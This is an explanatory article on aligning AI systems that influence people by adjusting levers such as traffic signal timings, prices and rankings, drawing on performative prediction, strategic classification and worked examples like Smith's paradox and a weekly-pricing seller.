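# Aligning AI that steers people indirectly by reshaping their environment

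## How an AI system steers people without addressing them

A *steering system* is an AI system that influences people mainly by changing the conditions in which they act, rather than by saying anything to them. It might set how long a traffic light stays green, the order in which a shop lists its goods, the price of a ride, or which option is preset. The thing it sets is its *lever*. *Adaptation* is any change in people's behaviour that comes from the lever or from what they believe about it. Adaptation is a large part of what makes these systems hard to align with what people want, because a designer tunes the lever to how people behave, and the lever then changes that behaviour.

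A small traffic example, known as Smith's paradox, illustrates the difficulty. In the version in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), two roads run from the same origin to one signalised junction. Each takes a minute to drive when empty. While its light is green, the wide road can discharge 60 vehicles a minute and the narrow road 30. Thirty-five vehicles arrive every minute, and each one-minute signal cycle has 48 seconds of green for the narrow road and 12 for the wide one. Drivers spread out until neither road is quicker, which puts 23.6 vehicles a minute on the narrow road and 11.4 on the wide one. Every trip then takes 2.11 minutes.

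An engineer now checks the timing against a traditional rule, under which both approaches should be equally full relative to their capacity. The narrow road is at 98.2 per cent and the wide one at 95.3, so the engineer gives the narrow road another 0.3 seconds. This would satisfy the rule if drivers kept to their routes, but the narrow road is now quicker, so some of them move to it. Once traffic settles, the trip takes 2.26 minutes and the narrow road is again fuller. The engineer repeats the adjustment, and the trip takes 2.43 minutes. After ten rounds it takes 5.11 minutes, after twenty it takes 16.58, and it keeps growing without limit.

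This happens because, in each cycle, a second of green lets one vehicle through on the wide road but only half a vehicle on the narrow one. Each second that the engineer moves from the wide road to the narrow one therefore reduces the junction's capacity by half a vehicle a minute. Total capacity starts at 36 vehicles a minute and falls towards 35, which equals the demand. If the wide road has the whole minute of green and everybody uses it, the same delay formula gives a trip of about 1.01 minutes. The engineer was adjusting the signals in the wrong direction, and traffic counts could not have shown this because they recorded only what drivers did under the signal timing in use at the time.

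Real drivers learn of a retimed signal by waiting at it or from navigation apps. When Fremont, California, lengthened its red lights to keep commuters from cutting through town, Waze and Google Maps had to account for the extra time, according to ABC7 News' *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic*. Google told the city that its program would not send drivers off the freeway to save less than five minutes, but ABC7 found it offering the shortcut to save three.

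### The loop

The engineer's trouble has a general form, a loop of four steps.

1. The system sets the lever.
2. People respond, some to the lever itself and some to what they have heard or guessed about it.
3. Their responses become data: vehicle counts, clicks, sales, refusals.
4. The system resets the lever on the strength of those data, and people respond again.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle on online platforms. Users' choices become training data for a recommender, a system that picks or ranks items for each user. The trained recommender influences their next choices, which go into the next round of training. The pace of this cycle varies widely. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) describes signals that adjust to traffic in real time, the first of which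 have been running since May 2025. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that most urban signals still follow fixed plans, which engineers revise only every three to five years. Outside researchers mostly do not know how often the large platforms retrain their recommenders.

Most of the problems arise at step three, where behaviour becomes data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast two cases. If a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch, so the prediction comes true partly because the platform acted on it. A traffic forecast has the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it. A wrong traffic forecast therefore tends to show up in the data, while a wrong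 recommendation can look right for a long time. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which the error reinforces itself. A program sends police to the districts with the highest predicted crime, officers discover more crime wherever they are, and the program uses their reports to send them back the next day. In the long run the simulated pattern no longer resembles the historical one.

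There is also usually nothing to compare the data with, because navigation services, marketplaces and recommenders intervene on whole populations, often with no untreated control group (*Social Physics*, 2026). The consequence for alignment, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), is that anyone who judges a system by its results has to understand the model and the intentions behind it, and anticipate how its actions will change the world around it.

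An operator in this loop can improve its score in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the lever to people as they are. Steering, in their narrower sense of the word, changes people so that the lever works better. A video service might learn what its viewers enjoy, or it might get them to enjoy what it can already predict, and watch time could rise either way. How far an operator can steer depends on its *performative power*, a measure of how much it can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. A traffic service with millions of users has a lot of this power, and would have less if a competitor took half of them. A firm with none can only learn. The loop may also settle on a setting that is best for the behaviour it produces (performatively stable) without reaching the setting that is best overall (performatively optimal).

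### Why an assistant is a different problem

An AI assistant influences people through messages or actions on their behalf, such as arguing with them or booking their flights. They can question it, ask for reasons or refuse, and the user's instructions supply at least a rough standard for judging the result. A traffic light has no user to instruct it, and the driver waiting at the red did not choose its objective. What that driver wants also conflicts with what the driver on the cross street wants.

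People's responses to a steering system also depend on one another. A shortcut that saves one driver time gets congested when an app recommends it to everybody, so a tester who checked the app's advice one driver at a time could approve all of it and miss the congestion.

The same product can address some people and steer others without addressing them. A navigation app gives directions to its users, and in doing so changes the traffic for people who live along the route. The City of Fremont's *Taming Traffic in Fremont*, a newsletter for residents, complained that saving commuters a few minutes had in some cases kept locals from reaching or leaving their homes. About 40 per cent of the cars on one stretch of Mission Boulevard were only passing through.

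### Levers, responses and costs in three domains

*Choice architecture* is the way a page, form or shop presents options, including their order and prominence, the default, and the effort each takes. The *default* is the option a person gets by doing nothing.

| | Traffic signals | Recommenders and defaults | Pricing and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lever** | Green times, cycle length, coordination between junctions | Ranking, prominence, preset option | Price, surcharge, pay per task |
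| **Who is affected** | Drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians, residents | Users, and the sellers and creators whose work the system ranks | Buyers, workers, competing firms |
| **What they can do in response** | Change route, departure time or mode; stay at home | Click, ignore, opt out, leave; click so as to train the feed; redesign products to rank higher | Wait, shop elsewhere, hide what they would pay; decline work; reprice |
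| **What the operator usually optimises** | Delay, throughput | Clicks, viewing time, sales, sign-ups | Revenue, margin, speed of filling orders |
| **Who bears the cost of error** | People held at the red; streets that receive diverted traffic | Users left with options they would not have picked; sellers who drop out of sight | Buyers who overpay or go without; workers whose income swings |

Responses can be more inventive than those in the table. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) models ten vehicles choosing between two routes. Once enough vehicles use one route, a signal lengthens that route's green from 19 to 31 seconds and cuts the other's from 21 to 9. Vehicles that can communicate may then form what the paper calls a club around that threshold. The model is deliberately abstract and shows only that such a club is possible.

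The last two rows of the table rarely match, because the quantity that the operator optimises often leaves out the people harmed by an error. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) explains more generally that designers set goals within their own area and ignore effects on other areas, and that for-profit operators do not bear the harm that falls outside the firm.

Public operators have the same problem. In *Effects of user adaption on traffic-responsive signal control in agent-based transport simulations*, Thunig and Nagel simulated some 33,300 commuters in Cottbus, Germany, and replaced the fixed timings at 22 inner-city junctions with signals that react to approaching vehicles. Travel time in the inner city fell considerably while the simulated commuters kept to their old routes. Once they could reroute, about 1,500 more trips came through the centre, almost all of the gain there vanished, and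 noise rose. Total travel time across the whole network still fell, by roughly 650 hours a day. The new signals therefore helped commuters as a group, but that total doesn't show the extra traffic for people living in the centre.

### Three ways to fail

A steering system can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

**The operator predicts the response wrongly.** Smith's engineer is the extreme case and predicted no response at all. The mistake is understandable, since Webster's method, a standard way of timing a junction since 1958, also takes the observed flows as given. More often the operator anticipates part of the response. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier work on day-to-day retiming let travellers change route but held the number of drivers fixed. A better model of people helps, but only to a limited extent. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in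 *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this limit is reached early, because a widely used new system creates circumstances that no past data describe, and because people who know that a system is predicting them may adapt to the prediction.

**The response itself does harm.** The forecast may be accurate in these cases. Trivedi and colleagues stress that a system can meet its specification and still make things worse once it acts among others that adapt. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, so each does what its owner asked while buyers pay more. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a less clear-cut case in a simulated online shop whose recommender retrains on its customers' purchases. Individual shoppers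 bought a more varied range of things, while demand across the whole shop concentrated on a few popular items. A shopper might welcome this outcome, but the seller of an obscure item would not. Such cases call for changing the objective or the list of people whose losses count in it.

**The operator gets the response it wanted, by means that people would reject.** Fremont's traffic policy comes close to this. The city first banned certain turns at six locations, with police enforcement, and cut-through traffic in the neighbourhoods fell by 70 to 90 per cent. Many commuters then stayed on the main streets instead, so the city slowed the signals there to remove any time saved by leaving the freeway. Hans Larsen, the public works director, told Government Technology that traffic on those streets fell by roughly half, but he gave no comparison with streets where the signals stayed the same. In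 ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, a city engineer told drivers who take shortcuts, "we are going to punish you by delaying you at our traffic signals". A commuter interviewed for the same story did not know the city was doing this.

Whether the means were objectionable depends on whom one asks and which theory of autonomy one holds. Residents had a council to complain to, and many had asked for relief. Commuters who lived elsewhere had no vote in Fremont, and at least one didn't know there was anything to object to. Trivedi and colleagues would say that forecasting skill cannot settle the matter. They argue that even a system able to foresee every response to its own deployment would lack something if affected people had no procedure for contributing what they know, contesting the outcome and demanding reasons. They treat such a procedure as a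 requirement for any admissible solution and refuse to weigh it against efficiency. This is a demanding position, but even someone who would allow the weighing has to grant that a more accurate model of Fremont's commuters would have made the delays more effective but no more acceptable.

### The algorithm as choice architect

Until recently, people arranged most of the choices that others faced. A canteen manager decides where to put the fruit, and a pensions office decides which box on a form to tick in advance. Writers on nudging call such a person a choice architect. Nudging means influencing people through these arrangements without banning options or changing their cost much. The architect has a goal, a set of possible designs and some expectation of how people will respond to each, and picks the design that seems most likely to serve the goal. This involves choosing both which option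 to favour and how to favour it, such as by presetting it, listing it first or mentioning that most people choose it.

Software can make that selection once it has an objective and a record of past responses. It is an *autonomous choice architect* when it also puts the result into effect without a person approving each case. A social media feed is the familiar example, since no employee picks the posts each reader sees. Unlike the canteen manager, software can arrange the options differently for every person and rearrange them as soon as that person responds. This rearranging affects freedom as well as efficiency, because the usual defence of a nudge is that people can ignore it, and that is harder when the arrangement changes each time they do.

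Some philosophers see a responsibility gap here, because it seems unfair to blame people for what a learning system does if they could neither foresee nor control it. The reply is that human choice architects have always influenced people indirectly, through the design of a form or the layout of a shelf, and that automation makes the influence more indirect but still involves people. Somebody decided to use the system in this place, set its objective, chose its data and determined what it may change. This reply is convincing for the overall policy but less so for individual cases. An operator can answer for telling a system to maximise viewing time and still be unable to tell a particular viewer why it showed them a certain video. But the operator also chose to run a system it cannot explain, so the gap hardly excuses it.

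An operator who is uncomfortable with all this still makes a choice by leaving a setting alone, because a list has to come in some order, a form has to do something when a person skips a question, and traffic signals have to divide the time at a junction somehow. People adapt to old settings just as they do to new ones: Fremont's earlier timings had helped make the shortcut worth taking. Behaviour can also vary under a fixed setting. Jiang and colleagues simulated downtown Denver with travellers who could change route or give up driving, and found that demand and travel costs fluctuated substantially from day to day even when the timing plan never changed. An operator who keeps a setting therefore needs to forecast how people will respond and account for who will be made worse off, just as they would for a change.

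## Choosing a model of how people will respond

To choose a traffic light's green time or a price well, an operator needs to forecast what people will do under each candidate setting. Any such forecast relies on a model of people, even if nobody wrote it down. The crudest model assumes that people carry on as before. More realistic models assume that people work out their best response, that they do so with errors, or that they learn over days. An operator can also assume very little and estimate the response from data. Each step towards realism requires additional data, and sometimes the crudest model is good enough.

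### The function that every model fills in

If θ is the setting of the lever, the *distribution map*, D(θ), is the pattern of behaviour that results once the operator has chosen θ and people have adapted to it, such as the share of drivers on each road. This map is the central idea of *performative prediction*, the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictions that change what they predict. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded it in 2020. The theory concerns predictive models, but its mathematics applies equally to a price or a signal plan.

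Let ℓ(z; θ) be the operator's loss when somebody behaves in way z under setting θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average of that loss over a pattern of behaviour D. The *performative risk* of a setting is its average loss on the behaviour that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The setting appears twice because it determines both how well the operator does with given behaviour and which behaviour it gets. Stability and optimality now have exact definitions:

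- θₛ is performatively stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.
- θₒ is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

Stability is defined with behaviour fixed at D(θₛ) while the operator considers other settings, whereas optimality is defined with behaviour changing in response to each setting. An operator can check for stability with its own records, by working out the best setting for current behaviour and comparing it with the one in use. Optimality is much harder to check because those records, like the counts at Smith's junction, cover only settings already tried.

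### Assuming that nobody responds

In the no-response model, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so an operator needs only the records it already has. The model suits changes that people cannot notice or escape, and operators too small to alter anyone's habits (those with no performative power). Many operators adopt it without deciding to, as Smith's engineer did.

Consider a seller who resets one price every week. At price p it sells a − p units, where a measures how keen buyers are that week. A high price sends some buyers elsewhere for a while, so a = 12 − 0.5 × last week's price. The seller doesn't know this. It measures a, treats it as fixed and picks the price that maximises its revenue, p(a − p), which is half of a. Substituting for a gives the rule that the seller is unwittingly following:

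p = 6 − 0.25 × last week's price

The price starts at 6.00, moves to 4.50, 4.88 and 4.78, and settles at 4.80. By then a is 9.6, and the seller earns 23.04 a week. The price is performatively stable because 4.80 is half of 9.6.

A seller who expected buyers to adapt would include their response in the formula before maximising. A constant price p then earns p(12 − 0.5p − p), or 12p − 1.5p², which peaks at 24 a week when p is 4.00. The no-response model therefore costs this seller 4 per cent of its possible revenue, which may well be less than the cost of building a better model.

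Short trials won't reveal the loss. If the seller tries 4.00 for one week, buyers still remember 4.80, and revenue falls to 22.40. Revenue reaches 24 only in the second week, when buyers remember 4.00. A one-week trial of any other price also lowers revenue, because 4.80 earns the most from buyers who remember paying 4.80.

The operator can tell that the model is failing when a quantity it treats as fixed moves after each change of the lever. For the seller, that quantity is a, which drops after a week of high prices and recovers after a week of low ones. Smith's engineer could have seen the failure in the traffic counts, which shifted towards the narrow road after every retiming.

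### When repeated correction settles down

When an operator fully re-optimises on each turn of the loop, as the seller does, the routine is known as *retraining*. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable setting if people's response is weak enough. In the form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give in their later survey, the condition is

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that behaviour can shift when the setting changes by one unit. The size of a shift is the least average movement that would turn the old pattern of behaviour into the new one.
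- β is the most that a one-unit shift in behaviour can change the slope of the loss, and so the operator's incentive to adjust the setting.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point while behaviour stays put. When γ is large, a small change in behaviour barely moves the best setting.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable setting by at most ρ. The seller's loss is its negative revenue, p² − ap, whose slope in p is 2p − a. Changing p by one unit changes the slope by 2, so γ is 2. Changing a by one unit changes the slope by 1, so β is 1. With ε at 0.5, ρ = εβ/γ = 0.25, which is the coefficient on last week's price in the seller's rule.

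If buyers react more strongly, so that a = 12 − 2.4 × last week's price, the rule becomes p = 6 − 1.2 × last week's price and ρ is 1.2. A stable price still exists, at 2.73, but a seller who starts at 3.00 moves away from it. The next prices are 2.40, 3.12, 2.26, 3.29, 2.05 and 3.54, each 1.2 times as far from 2.73 as the one before. In the fourteenth week the rule gives a negative price.

If the seller refuses to go below zero, the price ends up alternating between 0 and 6.00 forever. Under the straight-line formula, this earns an average of 18 a week, compared with 10.59 for the best constant price, but only because the imagined buyers refuse even free goods after an expensive week, return in full a week later, and never notice the pattern. The seller should have stopped trusting the formula long before this point.

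Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. Many real responses violate the assumption of limited sensitivity, because people or institutions act when a number crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where a pupil's chance of graduating jumps at the predicted-risk cutoff that triggers extra help.

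If people's response jumps at some threshold, there may be no stable setting. For example, an app might publish the probability that a bridge will be congested. If the figure is a half or more, every driver avoids the bridge and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the bridge and it jams. No forecast matches its own result, and an app that retrains on the latest day keeps alternating between 1 and 0. If the response is smooth, at least one forecast must match its result, as Herbert Simon argued in 1954. On a plot of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

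Farina and Perdomo found a remedy that works however people respond. The operator uses a *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single setting for the data it received. The operator then picks at random among the settings the method produced, and this mixture is stable.

Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is often such a method. If the bridge app averages every day so far, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approach ½. The seller whose buyers react strongly can also average its weekly measurements of a, which gives prices of 3.00, 2.40, 2.76, 2.74, 2.73. A seller could probably also draw its price at random from a mixture, but a city would struggle to defend a signal plan chosen at random.

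Finding a single stable setting is much harder when there are many levers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ exceeds 1 even slightly, the task is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly. An operator could penalise extreme settings to raise γ and bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

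Operators can also make only a limited number of changes. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture in far fewer releases than earlier methods. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, the average of the mixture is also stable, so the operator can use that one setting instead of choosing among several at random. The number of releases needed still grows in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters, and they proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. A few dozen releases a year could therefore be enough for a handful of signal timings, but not for a recommender with millions of parameters.

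### A stable system can still be a bad one

With averaging, the seller's prices settled at 2.73, where the seller earns 7.44 a week. The best constant price, 1.76, earns 10.59. The gap can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable setting is also the worst available.

Their example is purely algebraic, but it fits a bus company that runs θ buses an hour, up to ten. Frequent service attracts riders, so ridership settles at 1.5θ. The company values its service at θ times ridership, minus a cost of θ².

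With eight buses there are 12 riders, and the service is worth 8 × 12 − 64 = 32. An analyst who assumes ridership will stay at 12 calculates that six buses would be worth 6 × 12 − 36 = 36. The company cuts the service to six buses, but ridership falls to 9, and the service is worth only 6 × 9 − 36 = 18. The best number of buses for a fixed 9 riders is 4.5, so the company cuts again. Each round cuts the service by a quarter, until no buses run.

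Retraining has converged, as the theorem guarantees (γ = 2, β = 1 and ε = 1.5, so ρ = 0.75). Zero buses is stable because there is no reason to run a bus without riders. But any service would have been better than none, and ten buses would have been worth 50.

Miller and colleagues' example has this property whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, here between 1 and 2. If ε is below γ/2β, and a further condition holds on how responses to different settings combine, the performative risk is bowl-shaped. An operator can then reach the optimum by small improvements, provided it measures each one after people have adapted. Perdomo and colleagues showed earlier that stable and optimal settings lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of behaviour. For the buses that distance is 15, but the whole range is only ten wide, so the bound does not narrow down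 where the optimum is.

Accurate forecasts are no protection either. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster's probabilities can match the outcomes for every group of people, yet explain none of the variation between individuals and have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose that forecasting an event with probability p makes it happen with probability p. A forecast of one half for everybody is then perfectly calibrated, but each outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would come true every time.

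Each of the bus company's decisions would look right in its own figures. To discover the mistake, the company would have to run a much fuller timetable at a loss, long enough for riders to come back.

### People who work out their best response

An operator who wants to anticipate adaptation needs some account of why people adapt. The standard one assumes that they know the setting and choose whatever serves them best. This makes the situation a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg game*: the operator commits to a setting, people respond, and the operator chooses with their response in mind. *Strategic classification* applies the idea to systems that sort people by features which they can alter. In the form that Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives in a review of the field, a person with features x presents the features x′ that maximise

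gain(x′; θ) − cost(x, x′)

The gain is what the system gives to a person who presents x′, and the cost usually grows with the distance from x to x′. The drivers in Smith's paradox follow a version of this rule in which the gain is the time saved and changing roads has no cost.

Suppose an online marketplace gives a badge to sellers whose service score is at least 80. The badge is worth 10 to a seller, and sellers can use automatic replies to inflate their scores at a cost of 1 per point. Sellers with true scores from 70 to 80 then inflate their scores to 80, while those below 70 don't bother. If the marketplace anticipates this, it sets the bar at 90, and only sellers with true scores of 80 or more get the badge. This bar is performatively optimal if the marketplace counts only its own mistakes.

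This accuracy burdens the sellers, because one with a true score of 85 now has to fake five points to keep a badge it had already earned. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports the same problem in its experiments, where rules hardened against gaming rejected some qualified people unless they gamed the system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more general result. Within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, rules optimised for full best response place the heaviest burden on people, so an operator who adopts this model out of caution shifts the burden onto them.

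Some adaptation is welcome. If sellers raise their scores by answering customers' questions better, the marketplace's operator has the result it wanted, and raising the required score might only discourage them. Podimata separates features that affect a person's real quality from those that only indicate it. To use the model, an operator has to know which features are of which kind, what people gain, and how much effort or money each change takes. The usual theory assumes the operator knows what people gain and what each change takes, and that only their original features are hidden.

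The model is most plausible where the stakes are high, the rule is public and people have the resources to study it, as large sellers do. An operator can check it against the records. With the bar at 80, the model predicts that scores between 70 and 80 will disappear and pile up at exactly 80. If the records instead show a small, spread-out increase around 80, people are responding less precisely than the model assumes.

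### People who respond with errors

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan et al., 2021) keeps the gains and costs but adds a random error to the features each person aims for. The size of the error, σ, is the only new quantity, and setting it to zero restores full best response. With errors, total behaviour changes smoothly as the setting changes, instead of jumping. The operator's best bar is also less severe than under full best response, given the same limit on people's gaming costs.

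The marketplace shows why imperfect response favours a lower bar. Suppose true scores are evenly spread, and some sellers respond perfectly while the others never respond. A bar of 80 wrongly rewards responders with true scores between 70 and 80, and a bar of 90 wrongly rejects non-responders between 80 and 90. Raising the bar from 80 to 90 therefore reduces mistakes only if more than half of the sellers respond. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, adding even a small share of non-responders to a population of perfect responders can also leave retraining with no stable setting.

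The noisy model requires estimates of σ and the costs, which an operator can get by studying a sample of individuals. For a large and mixed population, the noisy model seems a better starting point than full best response because it needs little more data and does not assume that everyone has read the rule.

A model that predicts responses from people's gains and costs goes wrong when many people make the same mistake, because shared errors don't cancel across a crowd as random ones largely do. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who misjudge how much weight a system gives to each feature. They put too much effort into some features and too little into others, and the paper's user studies support the idea that people have such biases. These biases can leave the operator better or worse off than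 perfectly rational gaming would. In the marketplace, a rumour that reply speed counts most could lead many sellers to focus on it far more than their gains and costs would predict.

### People who learn over days

All the models so far describe how people behave once they have adapted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the time people take to adapt varies widely. Traffic may settle within hours of a navigation service changing its routes, while loan applicants can take years to learn how to meet a new scoring model's criteria.

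To represent gradual learning, theorists replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, which gives today's behaviour as a function of today's setting and yesterday's behaviour:

Dₜ = Tr(θₜ, Dₜ₋₁)

If the operator holds a setting long enough, behaviour may approach a limit, which then serves as D(θ). Jiang and colleagues' Denver study uses a day-to-day model of this type.

Slow learning can stabilise a system that would otherwise swing. If the earlier buyers with a response of 2.4 react instead to a remembered price, which moves only halfway towards the actual price each week, the swings disappear. Starting from a remembered price of 3.00, the seller's weekly prices are 2.40, 2.76, 2.72 and 2.73. The buyers' eventual response to any constant price is still as strong as before.

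The same slowness hides the benefit of a good change. If the original buyers, with a response of 0.5, have this kind of memory, a cut from 4.80 to 4.00 earns 22.40 in the first week, then 23.20, then 23.60, approaching 24. To fit such a model, an operator needs records of how people behave for some time after a change, while the lever stays fixed. An operator who has wrongly assumed instant adaptation will notice results drifting when the lever hasn't moved, or the same setting producing different results depending on what came before it.

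*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the operator's own speed can also determine who leads the game. If the system changes slowly, people have time to find their best response to each setting, so the operator leads. If it updates much faster than people do, the current setting hardly matters to them because it will change before they benefit from their choice. They learn to choose whatever gets the best response from the system, so in effect they lead. Ride-hailing drivers have done this by logging off together, which made the app register a shortage and raise fares, and then logging back on.

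Zrnic and colleagues found standard cases in which both the operator and the people do better when the people lead. In one, a system predicts people's quality from their features. People want high predictions and can shift those features by up to two units. With convenient units, the results are as follows.

| | System leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| **How far people shift their features** | 2 | 1 |
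| **Prediction error beyond the unavoidable part** | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| **People's gain in predicted score** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When the system moves first, its rule is already fixed, so everyone shifts their features as far as possible. When people move first, they hold back, because a bigger shift would make the system discount the features so heavily that people would gain less. If people can shift by one unit at most, the order makes no difference.

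However, the result depends on the strong assumption that the whole population acts as one player. A single person's restraint has no effect on a system trained on thousands, so each person would be tempted to shift further and leave the restraint to others. The drivers who logged off, for example, had to coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues also caution that they do not yet understand how the reversed order would affect people beyond these scores.

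### Estimating the response from data

If no account of people's motives seems trustworthy, an operator can vary the lever and measure what happens. Miller and colleagues propose first fitting a simple model of D(θ), then choosing the setting that would be best if that model were true. The seller charging 4.80 could raise its price to 5.00, wait for buyers to adapt, and find that a had fallen from 9.6 to 9.5. A straight line through the two points gives a = 12 − 0.5p, and the best price under that line is 4.00. The trial price was worse than 4.80, but the seller needed a second point to estimate the slope.

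Past records can sometimes replace a new trial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that adds the prediction each person received to the other inputs, then learns how outcomes depend on both. A navigation company would need to have stored the travel times it displayed and what drivers did next. The method can work if the displayed times contained some randomness or took only a few distinct values. It can fail if they varied smoothly with the other inputs and had no randomness, because drivers in identical circumstances always saw the same time, so the company can't separate the effect of the displayed time from that of the circumstances.

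Random assignment solves this problem. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) shows that an operator with data on randomly assigned decisions can learn near-optimal rules without assuming that people respond in any particular way. The learned model also works for many objectives, so a school could switch from forecasting graduation accurately to raising the graduation rate without collecting new data.

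Kim and Perdomo's guarantee requires that each person's outcome depend only on that person's own features and the decision about them. This excludes strategic classification, where people change their features, and *interference*, where one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Most traffic problems involve interference, so they are excluded too. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the requirement may not hold even in the school example, since helping one pupil may leave less help for the next.

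An operator who knows only a limit on people's sensitivity can still rule out some settings without trying them. Suppose the seller at 4.80 is sure that a one-unit change in price moves *a* by no more than 0.5. At a price of 2.00, its present buyers would bring in 15.20. Adaptation could move *a* by at most 1.4, which would add at most 2.80 at that price. The seller could therefore never earn more than 18 at 2.00, and it can rule out that price because it already earns 23.04. The same calculation for 4.00 gives a range from 20.80 to 24, which includes figures above 23.04, so 4.00 is worth a proper trial.

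These methods have hardly been tested on real populations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world, and they say that doing so could be very expensive or even unethical. Researchers test their methods on simulated responses, and one common pricing benchmark uses the same kind of straight-line response as the seller's buyers. Good results on these tests show that a method can recover a response specified in advance, but real buyers' responses may be harder to recover.

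The scarcity of real data is also the best argument for a simple model, even one known to be somewhat wrong. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Lin and Zrnic split the loss from using such a model into two parts. The part caused by the model's wrong shape remains however much data is collected, while the part caused by limited data shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Methods that assume no shape avoid the permanent error, but they learn far more slowly, especially with many levers. An online shop that can change thousands of prices a day may be able to wait for them to learn. An engineer who retimes a junction's traffic lights every few years will see perhaps a dozen settings in a career, and so needs a model of how drivers respond.

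## Retiming traffic signals as travellers adapt

Standard methods of timing traffic signals rely on the no-response model. They take a measure of traffic and work out the timing that suits it, assuming the traffic will stay the same.

### What the standard methods hold fixed

A traffic signal repeats a cycle that gives each group of compatible traffic movements a green light in turn. The *green split* is the share of the cycle that each group gets. Engineers also choose the cycle's length and the offsets between neighbouring junctions, but the split largely determines how much traffic each road can carry.

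In Webster's method, the engineer divides the rate at which vehicles arrive on each approach by its saturation flow (the rate at which they could pass if the light stayed green), and splits the green time in proportion to the results. Suppose 12 vehicles a minute arrive on each of two roads, a narrow one that can discharge 30 a minute and a wide one that can discharge 60. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, so the narrow road gets two-thirds of the green time. Each road then carries 60 per cent of the traffic that its green time could handle. This split comes close to minimising delay at an isolated junction, provided that 12 vehicles a minute keep arriving on each road. The engineer in Smith's paradox went wrong by following this rule.

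Under real-time adaptive control, detectors measure current traffic and a program adjusts the signals within minutes, so the timings don't depend on old counts. Liu and Smith (2015), in *Route choice and traffic signal control*, write that SCOOT, a widely used system of this kind, divides green time by rules similar to Webster's. They also write that signal designers typically ignore how timings affect drivers' routes. The program can follow a shift in traffic, but it doesn't account for the possibility that its own earlier timings caused the shift.

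Adaptive signals can still save a lot of time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* reports savings of up to 51 per cent on weekdays in a pilot at four locations around Phoenix, and just over 9 per cent overall across eight corridors in Florida. These figures cover only the retimed roads, so they do not show whether those roads drew traffic from elsewhere. In the Cottbus simulation, rerouting cancelled almost all of the gain in the inner city.

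In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) describes the usual setup for traffic signals. At each step, the program receives a description of the junction, such as the queue in each lane, chooses which movements get green next, and then receives a score based on queues or delay. Training counts later scores as well as the immediate one, so the program can learn not to clear one queue by soon creating another. However, the later scores normally cover the same simulated period of traffic, whereas drivers may change their habits over weeks.

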